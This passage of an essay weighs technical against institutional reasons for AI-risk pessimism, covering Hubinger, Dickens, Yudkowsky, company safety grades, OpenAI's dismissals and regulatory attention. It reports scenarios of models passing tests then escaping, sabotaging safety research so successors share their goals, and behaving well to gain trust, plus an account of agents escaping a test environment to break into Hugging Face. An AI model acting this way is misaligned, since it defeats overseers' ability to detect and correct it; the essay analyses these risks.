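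He also thought an Apollo-sized problem was still very possible, because developers hadn't reached the difficult part. People could still read what a model had done and judge whether it was acceptable, but this may stop working once models are much smarter than their overseers. The misaligned models that researchers had found were also bad at hiding their misalignment. He worried most that developers would train AI heavily on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, where gaining resources and influence helps a model succeed. In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, similarly said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet.

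Hubinger's confidence about the easy level is partly confidence in institutions. He adapted the essay from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, and when he writes that "we" are up to the challenge, it isn't entirely clear whether he means the company or humanity. The difference matters because a careful company can do all the required work and still lose a race to a careless one. Hubinger warns that a race might leave too little time for the hard version.

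Michael Dickens disagreed in January 2026, in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*. He thought humanity wasn't up to even a problem that easy unless governments and developers began to take the risk of extinction more seriously. He asked readers to imagine building a steam-powered vehicle in 1765, when steam pumps existed but nobody had needed brakes, in a world where any mistake kills the builder. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built such a vehicle a few years later, without brakes, and allegedly drove it into a wall.

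Dickens describes two ways to fail. In one, a developer aligns a system that is almost powerful enough to be dangerous, then uses the same methods to build a superintelligence. The methods no longer work. A little tinkering would fix them, but the new system passes its tests and escapes before anyone can do it. In the other, the developer knows how to align a superintelligence but skips the work because it fears a competitor or wants power.

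One commenter objected that the steam-engine level of difficulty might already include the assumption that methods tested on weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. If so, anyone who doubts that they carry over thinks alignment is harder than a steam engine. This is a fair objection to the story about failed methods, but the rushed launch can go wrong without any extra technical difficulty. If alignment takes 1 unit of effort and a company puts in half a unit, the company fails even though the problem is easy.

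Dickens seems more worried about the first story, judging by his estimates. If alignment is easy and the methods carry over, he puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at about 10%. He calls that "ludicrously high", but it is much lower than his overall estimate. Much of his disagreement with Hubinger therefore seems to be about what counts as easy, and a smaller part about whether companies will do even the easy work.

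What people mean by "easy" also depends on whether they expect developers to get a second try. In the discussion under *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, one optimist argued that alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls. The optimist thought failures would be survivable because progress is smooth and no single new model could suddenly take over. This claim is partly technical, but it also depends on developers learning from their failures. The optimist also said that current investment seemed to be working, and that if everyone quit, "we'd be in terrible shape".

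Hubinger replied that developers might get only one chance even if no model could seize power directly. Companies will probably use each model to help design the next, and a misaligned model could sabotage safety research so that its successor shared its goals. That would compromise later attempts. Retries reduce the effort needed on any single attempt only if developers can tell that an attempt has failed.

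### Survey questions that would separate the beliefs

To measure how technically difficult people think alignment is, a survey has to specify how much effort will go into it. It could ask: "Suppose no one builds superintelligence for ten years, and 10,000 capable researchers work on alignment throughout. How likely is it that they could then build one that reliably pursues its developers' goals?" A low answer would show technical pessimism even if the respondent thinks no government would ever allow a ten-year delay.

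Asking about three months, two years and ten years would be better still. Someone whose answers rise from 10% to 80% thinks that time and effort would usually solve the problem. Someone who answers 10% each time is much more pessimistic about the technical problem itself. Ana and Carla would give different answers to these questions, although both put the chance of failure at 70%.

To measure institutional competence, the survey should instead describe the problem: "Suppose alignment needs five more years of work, and any superintelligence built sooner would probably escape human control. The evidence is strong, but some prominent experts dispute it. How likely is it that nobody builds one sooner?" Without the sentence about disputed evidence, respondents might assume that everyone understands the danger. The question would then measure whether they expect institutions to show restraint and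 coordinate, but not whether they expect institutions to recognize the danger.

A survey could fix Carlsmith's third premise with a small change, by replacing "superficially attractive to deploy" with a named set of safety tests and saying where the owners will use the system. By contrast, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked whether researchers will solve alignment by 2030, which depends on how much work alignment takes, how many people work on it and how soon they start.

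Some technical plans state their institutional assumptions. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that a responsible company is in the lead and that its leaders would make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. A reader can think the plan would work under those conditions and still doubt that any company will meet them. The roadmap also says that its overall strategy and its safety work aren't fully separate, since the decision to pause depends on how well the safety work is going.

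No survey wording can completely separate the difficulty of alignment from the behavior of institutions. Companies choose what kind of AI to build, and a cautious one might choose a design that is easier to align, so institutions have some influence on how much effort alignment needs as well as how much it gets. But a survey could specify the design along with the time and the number of researchers. If people who gave low answers to the question about ten years of research also gave low answers to the one about restraint, overlap in the questions' meaning would be a much less likely explanation for the pattern.

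## Why do some people expect governments and AI companies to fail?

Many institutional pessimists apply a general argument about society to AI. They think society predictably leaves important, solvable problems unsolved because nobody who could solve them has an incentive to do so. This thesis, called civilizational inadequacy, comes largely from *Inadequate Equilibria*, a 2017 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

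### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate systems

Yudkowsky starts with financial markets. The stock market is roughly efficient because anyone who notices an underpriced share can buy it, which pushes the price up. So an outsider who thinks a large company's share price is obviously wrong is probably mistaken.

A market is inexploitable if people can't profit from its mistakes. House prices in a city may be far too high, and plenty of people may know it, but it's hard to bet on prices falling. So someone can reasonably think the prices are wrong without expecting to profit from it.

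A system is adequate if people already use the cheap ways to get something they want, such as saving lives. A health system would be inadequate if a well-known treatment could save lives for ten dollars each and nobody used it. Inadequate systems are usually inexploitable as well, because anyone who could gain money or prestige by fixing the problem would probably have done so already.

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy into three categories. In one, the people who make a decision don't benefit from making it well. A landlord may skimp on insulation because the tenants pay for the heating. In another, someone has information but can't get it to the people who need it. A buyer who can't tell a good used car from a bad one won't pay extra for a good one, so owners of good cars stop selling them.

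Yudkowsky considers bad Nash equilibria the most important category. These are situations that could be better but that nobody can improve by changing only their own behavior. For example, scientists might all prefer to publish in free journals, but a young scientist who does it alone may not get a job. One way out is a platform where people promise to change if enough others promise too. According to one *Book Review*, Yudkowsky joked that Kickstarter is already such a platform, but we use it to fund trinkets and video games.

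### The Bank of Japan

One of the book's main examples is Japan's central bank. Yudkowsky argued that before 2013 the Bank of Japan created too little money, and that this cost the country trillions of dollars in real economic growth. He isn't an economist, but economics bloggers who criticized the bank convinced him, and he thought he was right to trust them over the bank's own experts.

Japanese share prices could still be efficient, since traders expected the Bank of Japan to keep its policy and priced shares accordingly. The bank's mistake was inexploitable, because a trader who spotted it couldn't profit without knowing when the bank would change course. But the system was inadequate if the country could gain trillions of dollars just by creating more money. This would be because the decision-makers didn't benefit. A central banker doesn't get a share of the country's extra growth, and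 may lose the respect of other central bankers by trying something unusual.

In 2013 Haruhiko Kuroda, the new governor of the Bank of Japan, began creating much more money, and Yudkowsky took the results as strong evidence that the bloggers had been right. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, argued that the figures don't support this. Japan produced roughly $5 trillion of goods and services a year, so losing even $2 trillion over a decade would have meant producing about 4% less than it could have every year. Fixing a mistake that large should have made a visible difference, but from 2013 to 2017 the economy grew by only about 1% a year after inflation.

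Scott Sumner, one of the bloggers Yudkowsky had relied on, agreed that "trillions" seemed excessive but thought the new policy had helped. Unemployment fell well below its level in the small boom of 2006, and economic growth held up even though the working-age population was growing much more slowly than before. Other readers pointed out that inflation hardly rose, so the bank may never have created enough money to test the theory. Yudkowsky may well have been right that the bank was too cautious, but wrong about how much its caution cost and how strongly later events supported his view.

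The main criticism of the book is that it encourages this sort of overconfidence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson admired the book in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, and described its central question as when, if ever, it is rational to act as if you know better than the leading experts. Yudkowsky's answer depends heavily on the experts' incentives. But most experts have imperfect incentives, so a reader who wants to dismiss them can nearly always find an excuse.

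Some defenders replied that the Bank of Japan is an illustration of the theory, not its main evidence. Barnett agreed that most of the book still holds up. But Yudkowsky had presumably picked a case where he felt especially sure he had beaten the experts, so a mistake there is some evidence that he beats them less often than he thinks.

It's also fairly easy to show that AI companies have bad incentives, but much harder to work out how far short their efforts will fall. People who habitually trust their own judgment over the experts' could also be more prone to both kinds of pessimism, since they can reject an engineer's assurances about alignment as readily as an official's about regulation.

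### Competition between companies and states

An AI company can make a lot of money by releasing a system early, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, the value Calcalist mentioned in August 2026 for OpenAI's possible stock-market listing. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that releasing a system a month early would earn the company an extra $1 billion but add a small chance of a disaster that would bankrupt it and do $100 trillion of damage.

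| Added chance of disaster | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to the world |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005% | $5 million | $500 million |
| 0.01% | $100 million | $10 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | $1 trillion |

If the world gains the same $1 billion as the company, an early release is worth it for both at a 0.0005% risk. At 0.01%, it is still worth it for the company but not for the world. At 1%, even a completely selfish company would wait, so bad incentives alone don't explain why a company would take a risk that large. The company might think the risk is much smaller than its critics do, or it might expect a rival to release a similar system anyway, so that waiting wouldn't make anyone safer.

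Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, described a similar problem when he left OpenAI in 2024. He wrote that private and societal interests diverge, and that companies cut corners partly because it is hard to make credible safety commitments or to check whether others are keeping theirs (quoted in Fortune, 2024). A company has less reason to be careful if it can't tell whether its rival is.

Companies' recent behavior fits this account quite well. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their systems became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and DeepMind's chief executive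 has said he would support a pause. But they want several well-funded companies, including some in the US and China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify.

The companies know about the danger and talk about it openly, but they seem stuck in a bad equilibrium. A conditional promise to pause is a sensible first step out of it. Kickstarter pledges are also conditional, but backers know how much money the project needs and when the deadline is. The companies haven't specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

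The institute's reviewers found that companies rarely put numbers on their danger thresholds, so outsiders can't easily tell when one has been crossed. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it isn't clear who at DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has thresholds but no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that crosses one.

Governments could change these incentives with fines, licenses or bans, and they can act quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model within days of its release, citing national security. But governments also compete with each other and want powerful AI for themselves. Between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use. A government that fears a rival's military AI has a reason to hurry the companies it is supposed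 to restrain. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) summed up the institute's findings by noting that the voluntary system had started to erode before governments had a lasting replacement, although some new safety laws exist.

### Soares's *Catch-22* prediction

Soares expected this pressure to produce a badly bungled crisis. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he predicted that everyone would be "fumbling and bumbling" and that the crisis would resemble *Catch-22*, Joseph Heller's novel about the absurdities of military life, more than *Saving Private Ryan*, a war film in which soldiers dutifully carry out a clear mission.

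In one scenario Soares described, developers find that an AI system is planning to kill everyone, so they retrain it until it no longer seems to be making such plans. Safety researchers warn that this will only hide the problem, but the developers go ahead. In another, the worried employees have too little influence to do more than protest. In a third, a government already has a copy of an unsafe system and is using it recklessly, so the developers decide it is less risky to deploy their own.

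The retraining example depends partly on how hard alignment is. If retraining does remove the dangerous plans, the developers are competently fixing a fault and the safety researchers are wrong, so a technical optimist and a technical pessimist could watch the same events and disagree about whether anyone had been foolish. The example of the copied system depends much less on how hard alignment is, because everyone could agree that the system is dangerous and still end up deploying it.

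Carlsmith could easily imagine the copied system, but he expected a much stronger reaction if the head of a leading company saw an AI's step-by-step plan to kill everyone. He was less sure how people would react to subtler signs. He thought an exaggerated public backlash to small accidents might even help, and so might slow bureaucracy.

Soares cited the 2016 elections and the response to the coronavirus as evidence for his view of the world, and Carlsmith agreed that both were instructive. But the elections are weak evidence of incompetence, because people who liked the results could take them as a sign that the system was working.

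### Dickens's argument

In January 2026, Dickens doubted that humanity could handle even an alignment problem as easy as the steam engine. That March, he argued more broadly that a civilization that was going to solve alignment on purpose would look different from ours. It would look more like the Apollo program, with engineers working out tiny details and planning for remote possibilities, and less like the response to COVID-19. He thinks that if we solve alignment anyway, it will be because we got lucky.

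Much of Dickens's evidence is about AI companies' standards. Cryptographers usually spend two to five years trying to break a new algorithm before anyone relies on it. AI companies have no comparable practice, although they say the stakes could be far higher. Several plan to have AI systems do much of the alignment research, which he takes as an admission that humans can't do it in time. He also complains that companies lobby against safety rules, make employees sign agreements not to criticize them, and drop safety commitments that become hard to keep.

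Dickens rejects the usual excuse that a careful company has to hurry because a careless one would otherwise build superintelligence first. Suppose there is a 50% chance of extinction if one company builds it and a 75% chance if its rivals do. The first company might be right to race, but the risk would still be at least 50%. Dickens says he doesn't know anyone who supports racing at such odds, and the people he knows of who want to race all put the risk at around 25% or less.

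Dickens can't see how anyone who accepts his evidence could put the risk of extinction below 25%, but a technical optimist could. Suppose a civilization as careless as ours would fail at a hard version of alignment 90% of the time and at an easy version 10% of the time, which is roughly Dickens's own earlier estimate. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that alignment is hard would then put the overall risk at 18%. To reach 25%, they would need to put that chance at about 19%. His evidence about institutions therefore supports his conclusion only when combined with some technical pessimism.

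Some of the evidence is similarly weak because it assumes that the critic is right about the risk. A company that skips years of outside testing may be reckless, or it may sincerely think that its systems aren't dangerous enough to need it. If the company is sincere but wrong, it has misjudged the size of the risk. A company that fails by its own standards would be stronger evidence of incompetence, because that failure doesn't depend on who is right about the risk.

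### Grades and spending

Dickens cited grades from AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies, and said every company was failing in almost every category. The Future of Life Institute's grades from July 2026 are somewhat better. Seven experts on AI and its governance graded nine companies in six categories, using evidence up to June 3. These are the overall grades and the grades for three of the categories:

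| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Dickens's claim is too strong for the industry as a whole. Only 18 of the 54 category grades are an F, and the three highest-ranked companies have none. But his claim is about right for existential safety, the category he cares about most, which covers plans for controlling very powerful AI. No company scored above a D+ in that category.

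The grades reflect how hard the reviewers think alignment is, as well as how competent the companies are. A reviewer who thinks alignment is very hard will want a better plan before giving it a passing grade. One reviewer criticized companies for relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, because "detection is not prevention". That is a technical opinion as much as a complaint about management. Anyone who cites the existential-safety grades as a reason for institutional pessimism is probably also relying on some of the reviewers' technical pessimism.

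The institute also gives companies credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence and for answering its survey. These criteria measure agreement and cooperation with the institute more than competence. They probably didn't lower the overall grades much, since they count toward information sharing, the only category in which no company got an F.

Other findings depend less on how large the risk is. OpenAI indicated that outside testers finished testing a model only after the company had been using it widely internally. If outside testing is worth doing because a model might be dangerous, it makes sense to finish it before employees depend on the model. The weakened pause pledges are also fairly strong evidence. A company could sensibly drop a pledge after learning that the risk was smaller than it had thought, but pointing to competitors instead suggests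 that the company still sees some need for the pledge and doesn't think it can keep it.

Dickens also said that AI capabilities get more than 100 times as much investment as safety, which seems plausible. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending that year, much of it for AI. Roger's highest estimate for all the alignment and safety work ever done was 27,000 person-years. At a generous $500,000 per person-year, that work would have cost $13.5 billion, less than 2% of the four companies' planned spending for 2026. The comparison is rough, because some of the $740 billion has nothing to do with AI and the safety figure leaves out computing costs.

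Even if the ratio is accurate, it is weak evidence about competence. Airlines spend far more on planes than on seat belts, and nobody thinks they should spend equally on both. A technical optimist could conclude from the same ratio that safety already gets enough. Treating the ratio as a sign of failure also requires an estimate of how much work alignment needs.

### The OpenAI dismissals

In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and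 Balesni also worked on OpenAI's own investigation.

OpenAI said it had dismissed the three for a "breach of trust" after finding that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, without disclosing the details.

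The three published a letter on October 8 giving their side. They denied leaking to a news site concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its newest model, and denied acting improperly in their dealings with METR. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, without putting it in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting work and that she had asked IT to remove it. Balesni thought the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

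If OpenAI's account is right, this was ordinary enforcement of its confidentiality rules, which a company with dangerous technology should do. But if the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for helping outsiders find its mistakes, and made itself worse at noticing danger. Outsiders can't tell which account is right because the company hasn't published its evidence. This is a small example of Yudkowsky's second category, in which the people who need the information can't get it.

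Whichever account is true, remaining employees may become more cautious about raising concerns, and the letter said some were already afraid to speak up. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that OpenAI had earlier dismissed two other safety researchers. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had reviewed Carlsmith's report. Calcalist, citing the Financial Times, reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing its models' risks soon after it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The timing was bad, though others at OpenAI may still do the team's work.

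The three researchers also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI didn't end the work, and on November 16 it signed agreements with four outside organizations, including METR, whose staff would assess safety from inside the company.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", but the access they received was more limited. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who runs a safety research group, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people,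 and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program because nobody had forced OpenAI to let the assessors in, but thought it fell short of Altman's promise. Comparing the program with the promise gives better evidence about competence than the dismissals do, because anyone can do it without knowing how dangerous OpenAI's models are. OpenAI responded to a serious incident by allowing more outside scrutiny than before, but it did less than it had said it would.

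## Why do others expect governments and AI companies to adapt?

Many institutional optimists expect governments and AI companies to handle the danger better as AI becomes more powerful and more frightening, because people who see a disaster coming usually try to stop it. Optimists can believe this without thinking that governments and companies are handling the danger well today.

### Barnett's case against an "inattentive humanity"

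Matthew Barnett, who had criticized Yudkowsky's Bank of Japan example, made this argument in 2023. He thought many stories about AI disasters relied on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". In these stories, hardly anyone outside a small group of safety researchers takes the risk seriously until it is too late.

Pessimism about governments made some sense when people expected AI to arrive suddenly. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement building an AI that could reprogram itself and become vastly more capable within weeks or hours. Governments couldn't regulate such a project if they didn't know about it. By 2023, though, politicians had noticed AI. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had hosted an international summit, and leading scientists had signed a statement about the risk of extinction. All this happened before AI had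 done much harm. Barnett thought most of this attention came from progress in language models, with little help from safety campaigners.

He expected the attention to continue because people think ahead, often listen to well-informed experts, and naturally care about not being killed by AI. He also expected AI to improve visibly over years, which would give researchers time to study each generation of models and show how it fails.

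The point about visible improvement depends on takeoff speed. Two people with the same opinion of governments could still disagree about whether governments will cope, because one expects a much faster takeoff than the other.

Barnett also gave a 60–90% probability that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Regulators might require developers to test a model in a simulated world, use another AI as a lie detector, alter the model's internal settings to get it "drunk" before questioning it, or make many slightly different copies in the hope that one of them is honest. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had told Barnett that he didn't expect governments to require any tests that a deceptive AI couldn't fool. Barnett didn't claim that his tests would be foolproof, but he thought that if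 deception proved very hard to detect, researchers would demonstrate this and regulators would adjust.

Barnett was much less hopeful about the quality of regulation. He feared that governments would rush into rules based on poor models of the risk. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law that banned getting around digital copy protection, even for people who weren't infringing anyone's copyright. Some critics think it discouraged research on cryptography without doing much to reduce copying. Barnett also accepted that alignment might be so hard that no normal amount of regulation would be enough, although he saw no strong evidence for this.

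### Sleepwalk bias

Stefan Schubert had already named the mistake that Barnett thought he saw. In 2016, he defined "sleepwalk bias" as the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster. As examples, he cited Karl Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution and many old forecasts that the world would run out of resources.

This bias could matter a lot, depending on how well society's reaction would work. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 40% if nobody reacted to the danger, and there is a 75% chance that society will react strongly enough to cut it to 4%. The overall risk is then 13%, so a forecaster who ignores the reaction overestimates the risk about threefold. If the reaction would only cut the risk to 30%, the overall risk is 32.5%, and ignoring the reaction makes little difference.

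Schubert suggested two causes. It's easier to extend a trend than to work out how everyone will respond to it. People also confuse predictions with warnings. "There will be a disaster" is more alarming than "there will be a disaster unless somebody acts", since everyone assumes that somebody will act. If the warning leads people to prevent the disaster, it looks like a bad prediction.

He didn't claim that people always act in time, and he allowed that specialists in existential risk might already have corrected for the bias, or even overcorrected. It's also hard to judge from history how well people respond to warnings. Major fisheries collapsed despite warnings, and the world came close to nuclear war several times, so avoiding it may have been partly luck. A fair test would need a representative sample of old warnings, and even that couldn't include a disaster with no survivors to record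 it.

### How too much caution could help

Governments might also slow AI down for poor reasons. Carlsmith says people have used several technologies less than a simple look at the incentives would suggest. He thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted that nuclear weapons would spread further and be used more by 2021 than they were. People have also held back from human cloning and some kinds of genetic engineering, mainly for ethical reasons.

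The research group AI Impacts makes a similar argument about nuclear power in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. From 1978 until 2023, the US built no new nuclear plants apart from some that utilities had already started. That would have sounded very strange to someone in 1978, when people expected nuclear power to dominate the future. AI Impacts concludes that heavy regulation can stop one industry while the rest of society keeps progressing, and that this could plausibly happen to AI.

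Too much caution about nuclear power probably did harm, as Carlsmith says, but it might be useful with AI. If nervous voters and slow regulators delay powerful AI by five years, alignment researchers get five more years to work, even if the voters were worried about their electricity bills rather than alignment.

Safety work may also be starting earlier than it used to. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the philosophy of safety, contrasts the first cars, which had few safety features, with self-driving cars, which developers test extensively, often in simulation. It also credits biologists with early efforts to address the risks of recombinant DNA and human embryo editing. The essay warns that this change may not be big or fast enough.

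These examples are less encouraging given how much money companies could make from AI. Nobody was going to make hundreds of billions of dollars from cloning people, and a country that gave up nuclear power could burn coal and gas instead. Caution also has to slow the dangerous uses of AI. Rules that keep AI out of hospitals and courtrooms would delay many of its benefits, but they wouldn't stop a company from using AI to build more powerful AI in its own data centers.

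### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that people will stay in control of it. They doubt that anyone can identify most of the risks in advance. They therefore want governments to focus on resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage.

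Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals would help no matter how AI develops. These include protecting the free press, hiring more technical experts into government, requiring companies to report incidents, and protecting whistleblowers. They also cautiously support proposals such as promoting open models and competition, which would help if AI remains an ordinary technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

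Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few companies or countries. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and that falling costs would force governments to use ever harsher methods to enforce a restriction. Concentration also creates single points of failure, because a flaw in one model could affect everything built on it. A technical pessimist might see a strict licensing system as a rare sign of government competence, but Narayanan and Kapoor would see it as a mistake. The two sides disagree about which rules would be good, as well as whether governments can make good rules.

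They are also somewhat optimistic about the technical problems, regarding catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk and deception as an engineering problem. They argue that an AI will have to perform well on less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it steals them or ignores traffic laws, its owners will shut it down and redesign it. Developers can also inspect a system's internals, use other AI systems to look for deception, and rely on outside defenses such as better cybersecurity if a bad system gets through.

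The argument is weaker if a system behaves well on the small jobs in order to get the big ones. A system can also be dangerous before anyone gives it an important job. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment.

Market pressure might make companies more careful, but its effect varies by industry. Carlsmith notes that drug companies compete fiercely without a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, lawsuits and customers have raised the minimum standard. Narayanan and Kapoor point to social media as an industry where market pressure has worked less well. People know whom to blame when a car's brakes fail, but researchers argue for years about whether a recommendation algorithm has harmed society, and the company can continue as before. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others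 to resemble social media.

In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summed up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." In 2026 the pair still defended resilience in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, and discussed why governments had been reluctant to invest in it. That reluctance makes "on track" sound optimistic, though it doesn't make their advice worse.

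### Four cases of action before disaster

AI Impacts had earlier looked for historical cases in which people dealt with a severe new problem far in advance. For its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), a researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored them out of 10 for how closely they resembled early work on AI risk. Actions scored higher if they were taken many years ahead, against a new threat, and with little chance to learn from mistakes. None beat the benchmark of 7.24, the score for physicist Leo Szilard's attempt to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret in the 1930s. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty scored 6.14 and the Y2K repairs scored 5.76.

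The cases differed most from AI risk in how much feedback people got. Even Switzerland, preparing its mountain defenses against an invasion that hadn't happened, could learn from other countries' battles. AI Impacts suggests either that feedback may be so common that AI developers will get plenty too, or that AI may be an unusual problem they have to solve on the first try. Half-hour reviews can't settle which is right, and the technical pessimists and optimists already disagree about it.

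Governments have still prevented or reduced some dangers before the worst happened. Four well-known cases differ from AI in cost, profit and clarity:

| Danger | Cost of acting | Who profited from the danger | How clear it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K computer faults | Hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide | Nobody | Known fault, known date |
| Asteroid impacts | Small for a rich government | Nobody | Astronomers can calculate orbits |
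| Loose Soviet weapons (Nunn–Lugar) | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Possible thieves and smugglers | Everyone knew what the weapons could do |
| Ozone loss (Montreal Protocol) | Moderate, once substitutes existed | A fairly small chemical industry | Scientists could measure it |
| Misaligned AI | Possibly trillions of dollars in delayed income | Some of the world's richest companies | Experts disagree |

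The Y2K problem arose because many old programs stored years as two digits and so might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. The organizations that paid for repairs were mostly protecting themselves, so they didn't need much persuading. Some countries did much less and also had few serious failures, which suggests that part of the spending was unnecessary. AI Impacts judged the problem easy to fix, even for people who started fairly late.

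Governments have paid attention to the danger from asteroids, even though it may not arrive for centuries. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer wide within ten years, and it reached that goal slightly late. In 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. But NASA missed a 2020 deadline from Congress for finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 meters, even though no industry was lobbying against the search.

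An asteroid's danger is also unusually easy to check. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements soon settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor use YR4 to explain why they call misalignment speculative: research might show that the true risk is zero. But astronomers knew exactly what to measure, while alignment researchers don't yet agree on what observation would settle their question.

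The Nunn–Lugar program is more encouraging about coordination. From 1991 the US paid to secure and destroy weapons in the former Soviet Union, which had been its main enemy. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all the nuclear warheads on their territory to Russia. But the countries receiving the money badly needed it, and the US could help them without giving up its own arsenal. An agreement to slow AI would require the US and China to give up something they both want.

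The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the closest match to AI, because it restricted profitable products and needed almost every country to join, which every country eventually did. It is only partly an example of governments acting before the harm, since scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole two years earlier. The chemical companies could also make money by selling substitutes. Climate change involves similar science, but fossil fuels are much harder to replace, and countries have done much worse at limiting them. AI seems closer to fossil fuels in this respect, given how much the largest technology companies are spending on it.

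People remember all four cases partly because they went fairly well. The cases show that governments can act early, but not how often they do.

### Attention since 2023

Barnett's prediction about attention looks right three years later. Voters have wanted rules for some time, and politicians of both parties now talk about the danger.

More than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy, according to a May 2025 survey cited in Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*. By October 2026 the White House had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence. The Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee also supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

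AI then became a real issue in the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Among political groups focused on AI, those favoring safety or opposing the industry outspent the industry's allies by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. The industry also lost 40 of 41 local votes on data centers.

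Commentators disagree about how much AI affected the election result. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits voters' anxiety about AI and tech for the Democrats' victory. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI didn't decide most people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both could be right, since a voter can call AI a major factor and still vote for the party they always support.

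Much of this attention also has little to do with alignment. A voter may oppose a data center because of noise, water or electricity prices. Such opposition could still slow AI down, as expected under the argument about too much caution. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned short-term bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data center capacity. But companies could build some of that capacity abroad, and a local ban doesn't make the remaining data centers safer.

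### Legislation since 2023

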